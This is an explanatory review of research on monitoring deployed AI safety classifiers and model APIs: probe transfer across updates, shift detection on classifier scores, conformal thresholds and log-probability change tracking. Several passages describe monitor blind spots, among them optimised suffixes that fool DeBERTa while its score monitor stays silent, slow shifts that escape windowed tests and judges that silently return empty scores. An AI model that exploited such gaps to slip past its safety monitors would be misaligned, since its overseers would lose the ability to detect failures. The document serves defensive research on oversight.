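Several other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. An accuracy of 51.7% means that the classifier got 48.3% of the comments wrong. If 72% of those errors had high confidence, they made up 34.8% of all comments, but the paper gives 38.4%, which would be about 80% of the errors.

The paper also gives "silent failure rates" at maximum distortion of 35.2% for the base model and 42.1% for the instruction-tuned one. Its appendix defines that rate as a share of errors, but both figures are far below the 72% in the abstract. They may instead be shares of all comments, which would put 35.2% close to the 34.8% above.

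The expected calibration error rises from 1.2% to 22.6% in the paper's text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% in one of its figures. This error is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so a starting error of 1.2% with a mean confidence of 0.85 would require an accuracy of at least 83.8%. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of 77% to 82%, which makes the figure's 6.1% more plausible.

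For high-confidence comments, the paper's text gives an accuracy of 56% after distortion, but its figure shows 36%. Random flips pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so 36% would mean either that the classifier had systematically reversed its answers or that there were so few of these comments that chance could explain the result. The experiment's parameter list gives a single random seed, and the paper reports no repeated runs that could help settle the matter.

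### The level of confidence and its change

The main claim about monitoring fails even if the published confidence figures are right. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a mean confidence of 70% to 75% can look acceptable, and this is true if the mean is viewed on its own. A healthy classifier might well average 73% on difficult comments, and an alarm set to go off below 70% would not have been triggered.

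But the operator also knows that the mean used to be 0.85. Confidence in a two-class problem lies between 0.5 and 1, and numbers confined to an interval of width 0.5 have a standard deviation of at most 0.25. With 2,000 comments before the change and 2,000 after it, the standard error of the difference between the two means is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{2000}+\frac{0.25^2}{2000}}\approx 0.0079.$$

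The observed drop of 0.12 is more than 15 times that. With only 80 comments in each period, the drop would still be about three standard errors, even if the scores were as spread out as possible. The reading still looked healthy on its own, but it had clearly fallen, and tests that compare a recent window of scores with an older one are designed to detect this kind of change.

If mean confidence had instead risen above 0.9, as the noise calculation suggests it should have, the change would have been about as easy to detect. But an alarm set only for falling confidence would not have gone off, and the operator might have mistaken the rise for an improvement.

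However, the drop in confidence is a poor guide to how badly the classifier is failing. Treating the new mean as an estimate of accuracy would give about 73%, but the classifier was right only 51.7% of the time. Harder inputs could also cause the same drop in a sound classifier, as in week B of the invented example.

An operator who controls the update can rule out that explanation by running the same few hundred comments through the old and new models, so that any difference comes from the model. The operator can also count how many labels changed without knowing the correct ones. If the new labels were close to random, about half would differ from the old ones, which would be obvious even with 100 comments. Sahoo and colleagues recommend labelled test sets and a retrained classifier for every update. That would measure the damage properly, but the unlabelled comparison takes less work and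 would have been enough to detect the problem here.

They also ask whether monitoring embedding length might be enough. In their simulation, Gaussian noise of 0.02 increases the length by about 17%, but rescaling the embeddings to length 1 then removes the difference, so the operator would have to measure length before rescaling. Directional distortion of the same nominal size barely changes the length.

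### Updates to real models

Sahoo and colleagues say their main unknown is how large drift is in production updates, and they warn in an appendix that the noise they used may not resemble a real update. Other researchers have since reused probes from one version of a model on the next. They tested small and medium-sized open models, mostly on harmful requests rather than toxic comments.

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to later models that developers had trained from them. One successor of each base model had been distilled, meaning trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. After distillation, the hidden states for individual prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the originals, or angles of roughly 16° to 38°. The simulated 31° is therefore within the range of a heavy update, though cosines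 can depend mostly on a few large coordinates. In some models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine was at least 0.9998, an angle of about 1° or less.

The probes still worked after these changes. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. A change perpendicular to a probe's weight vector doesn't affect its score. Real training seems to move many prompts in related ways and leave most of their order intact, whereas Gaussian noise moves each one independently.

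On the distilled models, the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before but raised more false alarms. At the default threshold, they had flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%.

Smaller updates can do more harm than distillation did in that study. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four safety-related properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and random seed. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, was almost harmless. The median AUROC fell by 0.006 or less, and none of the 840 quantised cases fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable.

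Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was much riskier. The median loss was about 0.04, but 43% of cases lost at least 0.05 and 13.75% became unusable. QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model, had a median loss of 0.057. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Probes for harmful prompts, the closest match to toxicity, had a median loss of 0.024 over all updates, and 4.3% of cases became unusable.

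These losses are serious for a safety filter but much less severe than the near-universal collapse in the simulation. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the hidden states. The published results cover ranking and recall, but not whether the failing probes stayed confident.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used the same setup with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes on XSTest by about 5 to 10 points, while quantisation lowered it by less than 4. The drop from fine-tuning is larger than Duan found for XSTest probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds, with a median loss of about half a point over all updates. Results can evidently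 differ a lot between fine-tuning runs.

They also depend on the probe and where it takes its input. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) carried probes forward through a model's initial training and found that one design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final version, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Probes transferred with little loss when they used hidden states from within a text, but only partially at the final position, where the model is about to answer a question. The toxicity classifier also used a final token, but from a comment rather than a question.

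Tests on real models also give little support to the toxicity paper's claim that instruction tuning makes harmful text harder to detect. Sahoo and colleagues found that the toxic and harmless classes were about 20% less separable in the instruction-tuned model. But that model was nearly seven times as large as the base model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. When Tsatsos compared models of equal size, probes for harmful requests scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher when trained on the instruction-tuned versions than on the base models.

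Real training can cause complete failure, though not always silently. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning on entirely benign data reduced the refusal rate of Granite Guardian from 85% to 0%. Granite Guardian is a guard model, a language model that checks requests and responses for safety. All of its outputs became ambiguous, so an operator could have detected the failure by counting replies without a clear verdict.

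## Watching one safety score over time

The drop in the toxicity classifier's confidence was visible only when compared with its old level, which a monitor can do automatically. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tracked the scores of four safety classifiers, which rate how likely a prompt is to be harmful, and raised an alarm when recent scores no longer resembled earlier ones. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used a single score to stop individual responses that seemed to be going wrong. These are two of the better results for single scores, but Leong's monitor detects only that the stream of scores has changed. Schirmer and colleagues set their threshold on the assumption that the stream stays the same.

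### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a moving window

Leong's monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set from the start of the stream. For any score $x$, let $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $\hat F_w(x)$ the same share among the latest $w$ scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two:

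$$D=\sup_x\left|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

Suppose 95% of the reference scores lie below 0.1, but only 70% of the recent ones do. The gap at 0.1 is then 0.25, and $D$ is at least that large.

Two samples differ somewhat by chance even when nothing has changed. For one comparison between $n$ reference scores and $w$ recent ones, all independent, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

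$$1.36\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1w}.$$

With 500 reference scores and a window of 100, this gives 0.15, compared with 0.19 for two samples of 100.

However, the monitor repeats the comparison after every prompt, and each repetition could raise a false alarm. It therefore needs a stricter threshold, which Leong found by simulation. Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. In a side test on one classifier, this produced a threshold of 0.187 with 500 reference scores and 0.292 with 100. A smaller reference set needs a higher threshold because its sampling error stays in every later comparison.

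The difference matters most when only part of the traffic changes. If a share $r$ of the prompts comes from a new source, the true gap is $r$ times the gap between the new source and the old one, so it can't exceed $r$. In the side test, Leong gradually replaced 30% of the prompts. The monitor with 100 reference scores detected this in four of ten streams, and the monitor with 500 detected it in all ten. The main experiment used the weaker arrangement, with a reference set the same size as the window (100 or 200 scores).

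### Eight hundred simulated changes

The main experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs, though Leong had registered a plan for 3,600. Leong fine-tuned two of the classifiers for the task, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which are small networks with 86 million parameters each. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

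Each run started with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 from a different source. Some sources contained paraphrases of harmful prompts, or versions written in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English (Leong calls this change of language code-switching). Others contained harmful passages inside long harmless texts, or jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) from public collections. The last contained harmful prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa.

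Leong counted a detection as validated if the alarm came after the switch and a parallel run on harmless prompts raised no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It raised an alarm in every run, and the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. The alarm came before the switch in 68 runs, and the parallel run raised an alarm in 45, including seven with both problems.

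The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the delays averaged over both window sizes, along with the share of harmless parallel runs that set off an alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Code-switching | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Optimised suffix | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
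| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The shortest delays are close to the minimum for this kind of test. If every new score fell outside the old range, $k$ new prompts in a window of 100 would create a gap of about $k/100$, so a threshold of 0.292 would require about 29 prompts. DeBERTa's delays are all about 29 prompts.

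The slowest combination was Llama Guard on code-switching, at 93.9 prompts. By the same reasoning, this delay would fit if only about a third of the Singlish prompts received unusual scores. Leong suggests that Llama Guard's scores may depend little on surface features of the text, but didn't test this. The test material may also have contributed, because 20% to 30% of the code-switching prompts in a sample that Leong checked by hand were refusals from the model that was supposed to rewrite the harmful prompts.

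The experiment has a single author, Leong, who fixed two errors in the detector code in October 2026 and regenerated all 800 runs. The detection rate rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

### Alarms from a classifier that works

Leong made the change easy to detect by switching the traffic abruptly from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which a good safety classifier scores very differently. A large gap in scores could therefore mean that the classifier was working correctly. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of a loss of accuracy.

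The monitor can also react to harmless text. Leong's software cut each prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts. The classifiers processed only harmless material from those 200, yet DeBERTa's monitor still raised an alarm after 24.5 prompts on average. If only the other 100 texts had received unusual scores, the delay should have been about three times as long.

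When a classifier fails, its scores may not change. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with optimised suffixes that had caused DeBERTa to classify them as safe, and added them to the streams. DeBERTa scored most of them near 0.01, about the same as the harmless prompts before them, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.78 on the same prompts, though its monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. The prompts are too few to estimate reliably how often such attacks would go unnoticed in practice, but the results show that a monitor can miss a successful attack if it tracks only the attacked classifier's score.

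In a smaller experiment, Leong also ran a test on the classifiers' hidden states, which detected the change in all 120 streams. Its speed can't be compared with the score monitor's, because Leong examined only windows that already contained only new prompts.

### False alarms and slow changes

The false-alarm rates in the table apply to streams of 500 prompts. A service that classifies 100,000 prompts a day would go through 200 such streams, so rates of 2% to 9.5% would mean roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. The true rates may be higher, since one of the 50 streams Leong used to set the thresholds contained the same prompts as the parallel runs. The thresholds are also noisy, because with only 50 streams, the 97th percentile depends almost entirely on the two largest values.

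All of these harmless prompts came from one dataset, whereas real users also ask for code, stories and casual conversation. When Leong tested the DeBERTa monitor on harmless traffic from five sources, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic brought them down to 2.6%. An operator would therefore have to calibrate on a representative sample of traffic, and recalibrate when normal use changes. Leong had also removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts, so the false alarm rate may differ on unfiltered traffic.

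One way to avoid separate thresholds is to treat each score as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Leong converted each new score into a p-value $p_t$, based on how extreme it was among 500 reference scores, and multiplied a running total by

$$0.3\,p_t^{-0.7}.$$

An ordinary score with $p_t=0.5$ roughly halves the total, while one with $p_t=0.01$ multiplies it by 7.5. The monitor keeps 50 such totals, each starting at a different prompt, and raises an alarm when any total passes 1,000. The same settings gave false-alarm rates of at most 1% for all four classifiers, although Leong drew the test streams from the same 500 scores used as the reference. The method detected every change for DeBERTa and Text-Moderation but only 57% to 77% of changes for the two larger models, whose ordinary scores vary more, so fewer new scores look extreme.

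The moving window has trouble detecting small, persistent changes. If 12% of prompts come from a new source, the true gap is at most 0.12, well below either of the simulated thresholds. In another simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected at least 80% of cases only once about 20% of the prompts had changed. An older method called CUSUM adds up how far each score exceeds its usual level, less a small allowance, so weak evidence can accumulate. It detected a 4% change after about 930 prompts and a 12% change after 88. But Leong generated these scores from a bell curve instead of taking them from real prompts. On the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong has not explained the difference.

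### Reweighted conformal prediction after an alarm

An operator who gets an alarm knows that scores have changed, but not whether to keep trusting the classifier. Leong tried to answer this with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. Leong aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. If the set is empty or contains both labels, the system does not choose a label.

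The method uses labelled examples to choose the cutoff for including a label in a set. For each example, it measures how much probability the classifier gave to labels other than the correct one. It then takes roughly the 90th percentile of those values. If that percentile is 0.2, a new prompt's set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.8. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 gets a set with only the right label, one with 0.6 gets an empty set, and one with 0.05 gets a set with only the wrong label.

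The 90% guarantee holds only if the labelled examples and the new prompts are exchangeable. After Leong switched the traffic to paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard.

Reweighting tries to repair this without new labels. It gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic, using the ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

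where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the input probabilities before and after the change. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restores coverage under covariate shift if the ratios are accurate. Leong estimated them by training a logistic regression to tell old hidden states from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For DeBERTa, reweighting raised coverage on paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%, but on prompts with an optimised suffix it raised coverage only from 58.5% to 60.5%. It usually made little difference for the other three classifiers. For example, Llama Guard's coverage on paraphrases rose to only 19%.

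Leong traced the failure to the number of dimensions. Each hidden state contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and with only a few hundred examples the regression could separate old from new perfectly. It scored every old example as unlike the new traffic, so each received the same minimum weight of 0.1, which amounts to hardly any reweighting. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300, which an operator would normally take as a good sign.

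Compressing the hidden states to 32 dimensions made the separation imperfect and the weights useful again. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, both failed as before.

Even these recoveries may be less useful than they look. With two possible labels, a set that contains both is always right, and Leong didn't record how often that happened. Coverage of 88.5% could mean that the system classified most prompts correctly, or that it returned both labels for many of them. The labelled examples were also all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so the experiment changed the mix of labels as well as the inputs. The theory of reweighting under covariate shift does not cover a change in both.

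### A judge that runs out of tokens

Leong found another failure by accident. Some operators ask a general-purpose language model to rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 1, and limit the length of its reply to save money. A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning first, and those tokens count towards the limit. If the reasoning reaches the limit, the visible reply is empty.

With a limit of 16 tokens, three 2025 models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 100, 100 and 99 prompts, and each ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The empty replies came without an error message. Leong's software recorded them as 1, the highest risk score, and Leong at first thought training had made these models treat everything as dangerous. Software that recorded them as 0 would have let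 every harmful prompt through.

Limits between these extremes are harder to notice. o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens for half of its replies to simple harmless prompts to be valid, and 117 for harmful prompts with an optimised suffix. According to Leong's fitted curves, a limit of 60 tokens would produce valid scores for about 92% of the harmless prompts and 6% of the harmful ones. An operator who tested the system only on harmless prompts would think it was nearly ready. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger than the harmless ones, so their harmfulness may not be what made o3 reason for longer.

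A monitor of the score distribution would probably detect empty replies if they began suddenly, because many identical scores would appear at once. But if the limit had been too low from the beginning, the reference set would contain the same false scores and the monitor would show no change. Counting empty replies separately avoids this problem and takes almost no computation.

### One calibrated threshold for each response

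Schirmer and colleagues' monitor checks a response as the model writes it. After each step, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability $s_t$ that the response is safe or correct. The monitor stops the response the first time $s_t$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A method called conformal risk control sets this threshold, and the DeepLearning.AI article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* calls the system CRC Monitor after that method.

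Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) as an extension of conformal prediction to other kinds of error. Suppose an operator wants to miss no more than 10% of unsafe responses, and has 99 responses that people have labelled unsafe. Raising the threshold catches more of them but also stops more safe responses. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which the number of misses, $k$, satisfies

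$$\frac{k+1}{99+1}\le 0.10.$$

At most nine misses are therefore allowed.

The extra 1 stands for the next unsafe response, which brings the 99 cases to 100. The operator doesn't yet know whether the monitor will catch it, so they count it as a miss. Suppose the threshold misses at most 10 of the 100. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%. With fewer than nine labelled cases, no threshold would satisfy the rule, even one that missed none of them.

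All 99 calibration cases have to be unsafe, so if 1% of a service's responses are unsafe, finding enough in random traffic means labelling about 9,900 responses. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases and nine misses, the true miss rate will exceed 10% a little less than half the time and 15% about 6% of the time. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with high probability. For 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow four misses instead of nine.

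In most of their experiments they limited false alarms instead. The calculation is the same, except that the 99 cases must be safe responses and the operator chooses the highest threshold that meets the limit.

### Results against a richer method

For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues monitored two models on the MATH dataset: Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%. The verifier was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to judge individual reasoning steps. For harmful content, they used Llama Guard to score the Anthropic Red Teaming dataset, in which people try over several turns to make a model misbehave. They scored FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on FineHarm's training data.

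They compared the single threshold with e-valuator, a system by Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) that uses the whole history of scores. It trains a classifier for each step to estimate from the scores so far whether the response will fail, converts the estimates into a likelihood ratio and stops the response when that ratio gets high enough. The paper presents its results as curves. The DeepLearning.AI article gives approximate values for a false-alarm limit of 20%:

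| Test | Failures caught, single threshold | Failures caught, e-valuator | Share of response before alarm, single threshold | Share of response before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On three of the four tests, the simple threshold caught about as many failures as e-valuator. On Red Teaming, the threshold caught far fewer, which suggests that the history of scores is useful in long conversations.

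Schirmer and colleagues stress that the single threshold raises alarms earlier. But they average the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses late failures looks faster. If e-valuator caught the same 32% of Red Teaming conversations equally early, the other 22% it caught must have come, on average, about 97% of the way through to bring its overall average to 55%. The difference in which failures were caught would explain the whole gap only in that rather extreme case, but it could easily explain part of it. The mathematics results are a fairer comparison because the detection rates are nearly equal, and there the single threshold raised alarms 5 to 9 percentage points earlier.

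A 20% false-alarm limit would also let the monitor stop many correct solutions from a good model. Out of 1,000 solutions by Haiku, about 100 would be wrong, and the monitor would stop 75 of them. At the limit, it would stop 180 of the 900 correct ones too, so about 70% of all alarms would be false.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Schirmer and colleagues tried replacing the verifier's score with Mistral's own lowest token log-probability in each step. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, monitors using the verifier's score caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the log-probability caught around half. Stopping responses at random would have caught 30%. Measures that used the full token distribution did about as well as the log-probability. A single score can therefore work well for this task, but Mistral's own confidence was a much weaker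 signal than the score from a verifier trained to find mistakes.

Schirmer and colleagues state two limitations. The monitor can be no better than its verifier, and it inherits the verifier's weaknesses against deliberate attacks. It applies the same threshold at every step, although scores may depend on how far the response has progressed. For example, if a verifier is usually uncertain about the opening step of a proof, a threshold strict enough for the later steps will stop good proofs at the start. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each step and combining several signals, which other monitors have tried.

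### When the calibration data no longer match

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the responses the monitor receives after deployment. Schirmer and colleagues took both from the same datasets, so they didn't test what happens when the users, the model or the verifier change. After such a change, their monitor would keep applying the old threshold without warning that the guaranteed error rate no longer held.

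In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how much such a mismatch harms conformal prediction, which relies on the same assumption. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They kept the questions and trained weights the same and changed only the quantisation and the temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst mismatches. On three easier datasets, the average losses were smaller, from a few points to about nine.

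Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the calibrated rule keeps every answer above 0.25, so the set contains the first two. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves only the first answer in the set. The model still ranks the answers in the same order, so its accuracy hasn't changed, but the set no longer includes the second answer, even when it is correct.

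The same could happen to a response monitor if its operator compressed the verifier after setting the threshold. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the verifier's scores might detect the change, so that the operator would know to recalibrate, though none of these studies tested that combination. Doula and Mühlhäuser instead calibrated each configuration separately and used the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. This restored 90% coverage in nearly every case, but it enlarged the answer sets and works only for configurations the operator has anticipated.

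## Detecting model changes through an API

Leong's and Schirmer's monitors use scores from a classifier that the operator controls. A customer who uses a language model through an API lacks that control, but can detect an unannounced change of model by sending the same prompt repeatedly and comparing the answers over time.

Keeping the prompt fixed has two advantages over watching live traffic. Let $x_0$ be the prompt, and let $q_0(\cdot\mid x_0)$ and $q_1(\cdot\mid x_0)$ be the model's output probabilities before and after some date. Because $x_0$ stays the same, a shift in users' questions cannot by itself make $q_0$ and $q_1$ differ. The fixed prompt also removes most of the noise. Suppose a log-probability has a standard deviation of 1 across users' prompts but only 0.05 across repeats of one prompt. The number of readings needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard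 deviation, so 24 repeats would give an average as precise as one from 9,600 user prompts.

### Log-probabilities after the letter "x"

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) test for model changes with almost the smallest request possible. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities the API returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The prompt doesn't need to relate to the change, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout a model, so almost any prompt should show some effect. In their tests, using a 33-token prompt instead raised the AUROC by only about one percentage point.

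Identical requests don't return identical log-probabilities. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it rounds intermediate results. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. The customer therefore has to compare averages. For each token $i$, let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be its average log-probability in two sets of $N$ replies. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all $n$ tokens that appear in either set:

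$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

If three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and their mean, $S$, is 0.2. When a token is missing from one reply's list, Chauvin and colleagues give it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

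A permutation test turns $S$ into a p-value. It pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets many times, and counts how often a random split gives an $S$ at least as large as the original split did. If this rarely happens, the two original sets probably came from different distributions.

### A benchmark of small changes

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies on between 1 and 512 examples, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Each test compared ten rounds of replies from the original with ten from the altered copy.

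One rival method compared accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The other, model equality testing, is an earlier test that compares longer texts. The costs are based on one round of prompts an hour at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

| Method | Prompts per round | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
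| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probabilities and algebra questions overlap a lot, so the experiment doesn't establish that log-probabilities detect changes better overall. But log-probabilities are more than 2,000 times cheaper and did much better on the smallest changes. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted weights, log-probabilities kept an AUROC of at least 0.9 even at the smallest deletion tested, about 0.1% of the weights. The algebra questions reached that AUROC only when 6% of the weights were deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

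LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect. On the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. This difficulty matters in practice because LoRA is a common way to customise a model, and Duan found that LoRA could make safety probes unusable.

A test that runs every hour also needs a very low false-alarm rate, since even a 1% rate would mean about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint (a particular model served by a particular provider).

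### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they monitored commercial services. They sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. After each reply, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over a window of 100 samples.

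An alarm threshold of $S$ = 1.0 is high. It corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and the example above, with an $S$ of 0.2, would not have raised an alarm. The live monitor was therefore far less sensitive than the benchmark results might suggest. Chauvin and colleagues chose this threshold because they had no record of real changes that they could use to tune a lower one.

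The two windows also determine the detection delay. If a model changes abruptly, new samples enter the recent window one at a time, so $S$ reaches half its full value after about 12 hours and its full value after 24. A change that would eventually produce an $S$ of 2 therefore crosses the 1.0 limit after about 12 hours. The 12-standard-deviation condition only works if the running window ends before the change. Otherwise the rising values inflate the standard deviation, and from about the fourth hour onwards a steady rise can no longer stand out by 12 standard deviations. The published description of the rule doesn't specify where the running window ends.

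Slow or partial changes are harder to detect. If a provider moves traffic to a new model evenly over two weeks, each day differs from the one before by only about 7% of the full change. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, there is an 82% chance that it affects none of the 24 samples in a day.

The monitor found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models may be less stable than customers expect because the company that hosts them chooses the hardware, the serving software and the numerical precision.

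No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the monitor missed. On one endpoint, hosted by Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so that alarm probably came from a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

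The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

### Prompts with two tied answers

In February 2026 the same group published Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for APIs that return only text (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

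Such prompts are useful because of how temperature works. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the model's raw scores for them differ by $g$. At temperature $T$, the probability of the first token is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

With an exact tie, $g=0$ and $p=0.5$ at any temperature. If an update then changes $g$ to 0.01, $p$ becomes 0.5025 at $T=1$, and the customer would need about 360,000 replies to detect the difference at three standard errors. At $T=0.001$, $p$ becomes 0.99995, so the model goes from splitting its answers evenly to giving the same one nearly every time, and a handful of replies is enough to detect the change.

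An ordinary prompt, by contrast, can fail to reveal a small change at low temperature. If $g$ starts at 1 and moves to 1.01, the model gives the first token every time, before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights goes to infinity if the top scores are tied (for almost every direction of change) and to zero if they are not.

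Because computers round numbers, two tokens can tie for a model's top score, though exact ties would almost never occur among real numbers. Noise from batching can also tip a near-tie either way. To find prompts that produce these ties or near-ties, called border inputs, B3IT sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If a prompt produces two answers equally often, three tries have a 75% chance of showing both. Finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested.

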